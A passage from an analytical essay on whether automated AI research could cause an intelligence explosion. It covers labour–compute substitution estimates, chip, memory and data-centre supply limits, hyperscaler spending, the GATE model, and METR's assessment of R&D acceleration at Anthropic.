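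| Price of computing power calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The results in the right-hand column are qualitatively similar in every test, as Whitfill and Wu say, but those in the left-hand column are less consistent. The estimate of 0.89 is below 1, unlike the others, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. An elasticity of 0.89 would formally rule out an explosion unless ideas got easier to find. In practice it would be a weak constraint. With equal weights, research could speed up by a factor of more than 300 before reaching the ceiling, and a thousand times the labour would speed it up about 16-fold.

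The second version has a worse problem, because its estimate that experiments are irreplaceable doesn't rest on any observed change in how many experiments companies ran. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it in 2024 as on training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The second version's almost perfect fit to the data is also unimpressive, because they used training compute to calculate both sides of the equation.

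Whitfill and Wu's headcounts include sales and support staff as well as researchers. If companies hired more of these staff as their products became popular, computing power per researcher rose faster than the data show. Whitfill and Wu give reasons for and against each version of the equation. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10. Their results are a good reason not to be confident in either answer.

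### Rising costs and ideas that get harder to find

Progress can require more and more research effort even if labour and computing power easily substitute for each other. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort was rising sharply across many industries while each researcher achieved less. Keeping up the regular doubling of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

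In November 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked for the same pattern in AI in their post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that they found AI progress had accelerated but each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

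Progress can accelerate even as it becomes more expensive, if budgets grow quickly enough. If a company doubles its research spending every year while the cost of a unit of progress rises by 50%, it makes a third more progress each year. Once its budget stops growing, the same rise in cost cuts its progress by a third each year. Garicano and Imas's finding therefore gives good reason to doubt that progress would continue at its present pace on a constant budget.

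The past cost of progress is weaker evidence about what happens when AI does the research, because it includes the salaries of scarce human researchers, and AI could make that part much cheaper. The cost also depends on how a unit of progress is defined, since a test index can be built so that each additional point requires a bigger improvement than the last.

An explosion is not ruled out just because ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, ideas get harder to find whenever $\phi$ is below 1. If labour can replace computing power, an explosion requires only that $\phi + \lambda$ exceed 1, so growth in AI labour could more than compensate. The margin can be large, as it was for chips. If 18 times as many researchers supported roughly 20 doublings, each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before, and a workforce that doubled each time would have been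 far more than enough.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. But if labour can't replace computing power, Garicano and Imas's conclusion rules out an explosion on fixed hardware. The importance of their result therefore depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power.

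### The weak-links argument

Economists also compare a process with bottlenecks to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. An AI research project involves many tasks, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. If every task is essential, the slowest one limits the project's speed, and automating the others brings less and less benefit.

Tadepalli gives this argument a mathematical form. In his model, people move from the tasks that AI takes over to the ones it can't yet do, so those tasks get more attention than before. But there is still a limit. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is $\sigma$, research can speed up by at most

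$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table shows this limit when AI labour is free and unlimited. In the middle column the elasticity is zero, so the least automated task alone sets the pace, and the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law. The last column uses Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Elasticity of 0 | Elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
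| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

The argument is strong while people still do much of the work. Smith cites the writer Theo Jaffee's point that, in OpenAI's own data, AI hasn't fully automated even some of the smaller research tasks. But the limit rises steeply as the last human tasks disappear, so a weak link that AI will probably take over in a year can only delay an explosion.

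Experiments would remain a weak link even after AI had automated all the human work, because an AI can design a training run but chips still have to carry out the calculations. Someone who expects the weak-links argument to hold for many years should therefore put more weight on computing power than on missing AI skills. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats human labour and experimental computing power as separate possible bottlenecks.

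### What AI researchers could do with the same chips

AI researchers might first choose better experiments. If a company learns something useful from one experiment in ten, researchers who could recognise and skip the other nine would make the same chips ten times as productive. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste. The gain is limited because researchers would learn nothing from an experiment whose result they could predict perfectly, so some useful experiments will always be gambles.

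They could also run smaller experiments. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, AI that learned as much from runs a tenth of the usual size would have ten times as many useful experiments. At an elasticity near zero, this would raise the ceiling on research speed tenfold. But research would keep accelerating only if AI could learn from ever smaller experiments, and some methods work differently at different sizes. Whitfill and Wu mention that an algorithm that suits GPT-2 might be bad for the much larger GPT-4.

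The most direct way to ease a shortage of computing power is to use existing hardware more efficiently, and AI already helps with this to some extent. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. A company would need about 70 savings of that size to halve its training time, though more capable AI might find larger ones.

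But efficiency gains may not remove the bottleneck. If a new algorithm makes every calculation twice as useful, the company can run better experiments, but it can also train a better main model with the same chips. The number of experiments it can run at the new frontier stays the same. To run more, it would have to test ideas on models further behind its main model or spend less computing power on the main model.

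A company can also move chips between uses. AI researchers run on chips, so a company that doubled their efficiency could run the same number on half the chips and use the freed chips for experiments. Suppose half its research chips run AI researchers and half run experiments. If the AI researchers became so efficient that they needed almost no chips, the company could double its experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum speed-up would then be 4 instead of 2. Taking chips from customers would raise it further but reduce revenue.

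The most important reply is that the data contain no period of abundant AI labour. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, and they consider this very defensible up to 2023. Computing power was getting cheaper and more plentiful relative to people, so at best the data show whether companies could use plentiful chips in place of scarce researchers. During a take-off on fixed hardware, companies would have to use plentiful AI labour in place of scarce chips. The formula uses the same elasticity in both directions and at every scale, but no one has checked this for AI research.

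The formula also counts researchers without accounting for how good they are. Ten thousand average researchers sharing a small cluster of chips might add almost nothing, while one outstanding researcher might find a way to skip most of the experiments. Past data can't settle how often AI that is better than any human researcher would do the same. The reply is legitimate, but it can support pessimists as easily as optimists, since a workforce thousands of times larger might also run into shortages that no company has experienced.

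### Computing power and the size of a lead

A shortage of computing power would make it harder for one project to get ahead of everyone else. In the earlier illustration, a project that had 20% of the world's AI research and exchanged no results with the others had to be four times as efficient to match them. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would only double the project's research on its existing chips, so it couldn't keep up with the other 80%. With an elasticity of 0.8, its research could in principle speed up 16-fold and pull far ahead if its rivals didn't automate theirs too.

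If computing power is the scarce input, shared results also become more valuable. A unified system that never repeats a failed experiment would save computing power as well as labour, and this saving may be its main advantage over a divided industry. Separate companies could make the same saving by publishing their failures. A single project that owned most of the world's chips would have both shared results and more computing power, and much of its lead would come from buying hardware.

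### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Deliberately varying the amounts of labour and computing power would give better evidence. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity. In a simple version, an organiser could give groups of AI agents the same research problem and randomly choose how many agents and chips each group gets. Random assignment would replace company decisions, which depend on many things besides prices.

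Four kinds of group would be enough for a first estimate of the elasticity: one with a standard number of agents and chips, one with ten times the agents, one with ten times the chips, and one with ten times both. The last group would show what ten times the research effort achieves on that problem. If the group with only extra agents and the group with only extra chips each do as well as a group with 1.8 times the standard effort, the elasticity is about 0.5. If each does as well as a group with 3.2 times the standard effort, it is about 1. Larger trials would have to follow, because different elasticities would produce similar results at ten times the labour.

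Trammell, an economist at Stanford who also works with Epoch AI, has proposed a NanoGPT experiment that tests coordination by varying the number of agents. Varying the number of chips as well would make it a test of the compute bottleneck. The experiment would be cheap because NanoGPT is small, but for the same reason it couldn't show whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models, which is the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

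AI companies could run the decisive test. They would randomly give some research teams more chips and others more AI agents for a few months, then compare how much each team's methods improved a large model. They could also publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, still listed this division among the biggest unknowns. With yearly figures from even a few companies, researchers could replace the assumption that experiments always take a third as much computing power as training.

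## Chips, electricity, money and construction time

An AI company that had used up the gains from software would need more or better hardware to make further progress. Its AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but someone would still have to make the chip, fit it with memory, put it in a data center and supply it with electricity. Paying more can shorten some of these steps, but not all.

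### From a chip design to a working data centre

AI could speed up chip design the most, because the work is mainly intellectual. Engineers usually need a few years to design a leading AI chip, although Nvidia releases a new generation about every year by developing several at once. Manufacturing is harder to speed up, because a silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps that together take several months, and a better chip design doesn't make them much quicker.

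If the existing factories are full, the company needs a new one. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, cites an estimate of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. A new factory also needs specialised equipment and materials, whose suppliers can't expand quickly either.

Memory is already scarce. AI processors need stacks of fast "high-bandwidth" memory beside them, and the South Korean firm SK Hynix makes more than half the world's supply. It expects the general memory shortage to last through 2030. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the firm's capacity for 2027 and 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, the chairman of the firm's parent group said that wafer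 supply trails demand by over 20% and that adding supply takes at least four to five years.

SK Hynix plans to finish a $13 billion packaging and testing plant by the end of 2027, and Samsung and Micron expect new plants to start up in 2028. 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports that SK Hynix also broke ground in Indiana in August 2026 on a plant it expects to be a key American source of high-bandwidth memory by 2030.

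Supply can still grow during a shortage, which only means that customers want more than the factories make at current prices. Memory makers have already moved production from phones and PCs to AI, so AI companies can get more memory by outbidding other buyers until there is little left to divert. SK Hynix also has a commercial interest in predicting a long shortage, since customers who believe it will sign long contracts.

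The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them with satellite images and permits. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Tennessee, as having no working capacity in February 2025, and projected that it would have the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by July 2026. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is complete for fitting out the interior, installing the chips and connecting the network.

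Getting electricity for a data centre can take longer than building it. Lori Lovely (2026) writes in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that in most of the United States the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build, but the average wait for power is four years. The four-year figure comes from the property firm JLL, not an energy regulator. In Texas, companies had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new users by late 2025, over twice the state's record peak demand. Developers often apply for several sites and build on one, so much of this demand will probably never appear, but the requests still make planning harder for ERCOT.

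Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. The largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts that their owners intend to power off-grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Local governments can still block such projects. Lordstown, where OpenAI has a site, has banned future data centres, according to Epoch AI.

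A company can order chips, apply for power and start construction at the same time, so a project takes about as long as its slowest part. But that does little for a company whose AI works out in March that it needs ten times as many chips by September. Most of the hardware available during a take-off in 2027 would therefore come from decisions companies made by the end of 2026.

### How much hardware is on the way

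Those decisions involve enormous sums. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the whole year also grew:

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
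| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft had the money, but its October spending figure was $5 billion lower than its July one because other firms were late delivering data centre capacity.

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, where the computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

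Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt, and the difference implies that efficiency improved by roughly 40% a year. Epoch's list of planned sites points to slower growth in computing capacity, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, or a doubling about every ten months. But Epoch lists a planned site only after construction has started, so a project that begins soon and moves quickly could still raise the 2028 figure.

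Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 will cost about $58 billion at full size and have 1,531 megawatts of computing equipment, which works out to $38 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts the cost higher, at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. The four companies don't spend their whole budgets on AI data centres, but if they did, their 2026 budgets would pay for roughly 15 to 19 gigawatts at these prices.

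A developer that rents existing chips can expand its computing power faster than factories can expand the world's chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power, so there is a lot to rent. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 1, which belongs to Musk's rival company. Renting doesn't add to the total number of chips, so it does more to increase one project's lead than to speed up AI progress as a whole.

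### Whether revenue can pay for more

The five largest American cloud companies (the four above and Oracle) are increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing by only about 23%. The Decoder reports these figures from an Epoch AI analysis, which predicted that spending would overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. If both rates continued after that, spending would be 38% higher than operating cash flow after one year and 91% higher after two.

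The prediction was roughly right. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had a shortfall of $45.2 billion after capital spending, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which takes these figures from the Financial Times, also reports that the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results.

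Large companies can cover such a gap for some time. The five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Bank of America expects a shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calls capital the main bottleneck. Both could be right, because those three companies are much smaller than Amazon and can't borrow as easily.

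But spending can't grow by 70% a year for long without far more revenue. Epoch estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026. Four more years of 70% growth would bring it to nearly 12% of today's GDP. AI that could do most intellectual work might earn enough to pay for this, so the financial limit is strongest before such AI arrives.

S&P Global (2026) explains that an investment boom starts to reverse when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Oracle already expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029. Analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay almost flat until 2030.

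Forecasts of AI capital spending have recently been far too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Alphabet expects its capital spending to increase significantly in 2027 and has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*.

If spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would still grow for a while. *GATE* assumes that computing hardware loses about 30% of its capacity each year to failures and obsolescence. Suppose a company has been doubling its stock of chips every year, then starts buying the same number of identical chips each year. Its stock would be 1.6 times as large after one year and 2.4 times as large after three, compared with eight times after three years of continued doubling. It would never exceed 3.3 times its starting size. These figures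 would be higher if the same money bought better chips, and software could improve throughout.

Suppliers' fears can make a slowdown last longer. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors expected AI spending to slow. A manufacturer that shares those fears may delay its next factory, and its customers would face a shortage if demand recovered.

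### Three feedback loops with different delays

The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could drive its own improvement: writing better AI software, improving chip technology, and helping to produce more chips. Forethought also gives rough probabilities that each could keep progress accelerating without the other two. The delays below are approximate and are based on the lead times above and the generation times that Ord describes.

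| Loop | What causes the delay | Approximate time per turn | Chance that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Designing, training and testing a new model | Months, or less for small changes | 50% |
| Chip technology | Making and installing the new chips | Most of a year, even if design takes no time | 65% |
| Chip production | Building factories and the equipment for them | Two years or more | 80% |

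The slowest loop, production, is the most likely to keep going. The other two depend on new ideas, which get harder to find. Production depends on them much less, because doubling the number of factories and robots roughly doubles how many more they can build. Forethought's percentages are judgements, though, supported only by qualitative reasons in its essay.

The loops could also work one after another. A software explosion might run out of improvements within a year, but the resulting AI could manage construction sites, design factory equipment and direct robots. That could shorten the delays in the slower loops, although physical steps such as letting concrete set would still take time.

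### An illustration: a tenfold gain in six months

Suppose that a company's hardware doubles once a year, and that total progress is the growth in hardware multiplied by the growth in software efficiency. These assumptions are only an illustration. In six months the hardware grows by a factor of $2^{1/2}$, or about 1.41. For a tenfold gain, software must therefore improve by a factor of

$$\frac{10}{1.41} \approx 7.1$$

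A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings. Hardware supplies half a doubling, or 15% of the total, and software must supply the other 85%.

| Hardware doubles every | Hardware gain in six months | Software gain needed | Software must double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 10 | 1.8 months |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 7.1 | 2.1 months |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 5.5 | 2.4 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 months |

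The third row uses the recent growth rate of the largest single site. Hardware would be the main contributor only in the last row, and the industry as a whole can't build factories and data centres fast enough to reach that rate. A six-month take-off of this size therefore can't depend mainly on new chips.

A memory shortage does not rule out a fast take-off on chips that companies have already installed. If all chip deliveries stopped, software would have to double every 1.8 months instead of every 2.1, which is only slightly harder. A memory shortage therefore gives little reason for doubt to anyone who thinks software could improve that quickly. A shortage of computing power for experiments is a more serious objection to their view.

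If computing hardware doubles every year, it grows eightfold in three years, and software has to improve by only 25% to complete a tenfold gain. Factories and finance therefore matter a great deal in forecasts of a take-off that lasts several years, but hardly at all in forecasts of one that lasts six months.

### How GATE models these limits

*GATE* measures progress in the same way as the illustration, by multiplying the stock of usable computing hardware by software efficiency. Let $Q$ be the hardware stock, $I$ the yearly spending that ends up as working hardware, and $H$ the computing capacity that a dollar buys. With depreciation of 30% a year, the stock changes according to

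$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = IH - 0.3\,Q$$

Better software makes every existing chip more productive, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. A company with 100 chips that buys 30 more would have the equivalent of 160 old chips if the new ones were twice as good. If the new chips were no better but its software became twice as efficient, it would have the equivalent of 260. This is another reason a rapid take-off would probably have to begin with software.

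The model also makes fast expansion disproportionately expensive. If a company adds $x$ times its existing stock in a year, the total cost, as a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at normal prices, is

$$\frac{(ax+1)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a}$$

where $a$ and $\chi$ set how quickly costs rise. Epoch considers values of $\chi$ above 2. With $\chi = 3$ and $a = 1$, which are invented values, a company that added as much hardware as it already had would pay 2.3 times the normal price for it. If it added nine times as much, it would pay 37 times the normal price.

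*GATE* represents construction time as a cost, so a tenfold expansion within a year is possible in the model, though ruinously expensive. But a factory that takes two years to build can't be finished in two months, however much money is spent. The model may therefore overstate how much new hardware could arrive during a very short take-off.

*GATE* also caps computing power, because computers give off heat that the Earth must shed. The cap assumes the best possible conventional chips running on 1% of the solar energy reaching the Earth. It is about six billion times the capacity that Epoch projected for Colossus 2 in July 2026, so shortages of factories and money would limit computing power long before the cap did.

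As AI automates more tasks in the model, the economy produces more and can reinvest part of the extra output in chips and research. Users can add uncertainty about whether AI will deliver these gains, which Epoch expects to reduce investment. One imaginary planner makes all the decisions for the whole economy, aiming to maximise people's consumption over time. The model has no rival companies that compete for memory, keep secrets or run out of credit, so it can't show whether scarce hardware would hold back a leading project more than the projects behind it.

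## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

A take-off lasting only months would have to come mostly from better software, and most of the evidence on how quickly AI is improving AI software is inside AI companies. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and published the most detailed public account, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

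### What METR saw and how it measured progress

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

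*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) quotes METR's longer list of what it saw, which includes records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and internal documents about research that AI did on its own. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so its conclusions rest on records and interviews.

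The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Three unreleased models are especially important to the result. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively.

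METR then compared the growth of the index before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{index points per month since October 2025}}{\text{index points per month before}} \approx 1.9$$

The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models.

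METR's overall estimate of "around twice" is a judgement based partly on evidence it couldn't publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much the estimate depends on the method

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

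The assumption matters because AI ability has no natural unit. Suppose one model solves 70% of a set of tasks, the next solves 80% and the one after that 90%. The two gains are equal in percentage points, but on a log-odds scale, where every doubling of the odds of success counts as the same gain, the second is about 50% larger. A claim that progress has doubled is therefore partly a claim about the scale, as Ord's example of chess ratings suggests.

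The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, making its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing it with them would make its progress look slower than it is.

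Toby Ord reached the same figure using a different argument. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the line through the scores allows for that jump, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The unreleased models are evidence against Ord's reading, but they don't refute it. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue that ability jumped at Mythos and otherwise grew at the old rate. The later internal models kept improving quickly, which makes a lasting change more plausible. Rodriguez also cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders can't judge METR's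 other reasons without seeing them.

Outsiders can check part of METR's finding with public data. Tadepalli, whose model separates AI's efficiency from its capability, tried this, expecting to cast doubt on the finding, but Rodriguez says Tadepalli came away convinced. That is better evidence than another endorsement from someone who already believed the finding, although public data can't confirm how good the unreleased models are.

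All these figures concern well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Much research is messier, and AI's progress may not have sped up as much in skills such as deciding which problem to work on or recognising that an experiment has gone wrong. The benchmarks can also miss real progress. METR notes that AI's mathematics scores haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One reason may be that the best models already solve almost everything in many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

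### Why more training compute doesn't explain the speed-up

METR ruled out increased computing power for training as the cause of the acceleration, even though Anthropic uses far more of it than it did a year ago. Steady growth in training compute was already contributing to the earlier rate of progress, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

Suppose that progress came entirely from training compute, which quadrupled every year, and that each quadrupling raised the index by ten points. To gain 20 points a year, the company would have to quadruple its training compute twice a year, a 16-fold increase. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many parts of its work, so it could look for a change in the growth rate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

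This doesn't fully answer Ord's objection, because training compute can grow steadily on average and still increase in large steps. It also doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from computing power used for other purposes, such as extra experiments, which could speed up progress even if training runs grew no faster than before.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and said that this figure was substantially uncertain. The acceleration is the extra progress beyond the old rate, so AI's own effect is smaller than the total speed-up. If $s$ is the total and $a$ is the share of the extra progress due to AI, then AI multiplies the pace by

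$$\frac{s}{1+(1-a)(s-1)}$$

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which matches the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November revision.

| Total speed-up | AI's effect if it caused 50% of the extra | AI's effect if it caused 80% of the extra |
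|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |

Some of the evidence for the 80% is public. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that testing an idea could once take a day or two of programming, so some experiments were never run, and that people now test far more ideas. Another said people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. But a third said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

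Rodriguez also finds the timing suggestive, because the acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and if they did, the start date is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Its duration still needs explaining, and Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't have kept it going this long. This is more convincing for a single breakthrough than for hiring, since a larger staff can go on producing more for years.

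Anthropic staff also voted in informal Slack polls by adding emoji to a post. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the answers took little effort and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

The two numbers can nevertheless both be roughly right. In the formula that combines labour and computing power, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making labour 12 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of

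$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

That is close to METR's estimate of AI's effect. The agreement is weak evidence, because employees may well exaggerate and nobody knows the real elasticity. But it shows how people inside a company could feel an enormous change while its models improved only about twice as fast.

### What Anthropic redacted and how far METR's judgement can be trusted

In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

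Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe in public: important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is roughly the information a forecaster needs to calculate how long a take-off would last. Outsiders could use the estimates of algorithmic progress to try to separate AI's effect from the other causes, and the details of the bottlenecks to test whether experiments were holding research back.

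Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

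METR, which is funded by donations, has some independence from the companies it studies and has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It agreed that the risk from the models then available was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It objected to a small staff survey with leading or coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

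METR also depends on companies for future access, and it acknowledges that criticising their redactions could jeopardise that. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

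None of this gives a strong reason to think that METR exaggerated. According to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected much acceleration, so the data went against their expectations. The larger problem is that honest and capable people can misread ambiguous evidence, and METR says both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of what it saw. Outsiders might notice a mistake if they had the full data. As it is, they can examine the test scores but must take the rest largely on METR's word.

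### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same risk report was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded a factor of two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

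A difference of 0.03 is meaningless when the same kind of estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as METR's assessment, agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed it.

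Whether the threshold has been crossed depends partly on whether progress from all causes counts or only AI's contribution. METR's central estimates of the speedup are about 2 in total and 1.7 from AI alone. If AI alone had to double the pace and still caused 80% of the extra progress, the total speedup would have to reach about 2.7. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, given the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is still evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its progress.

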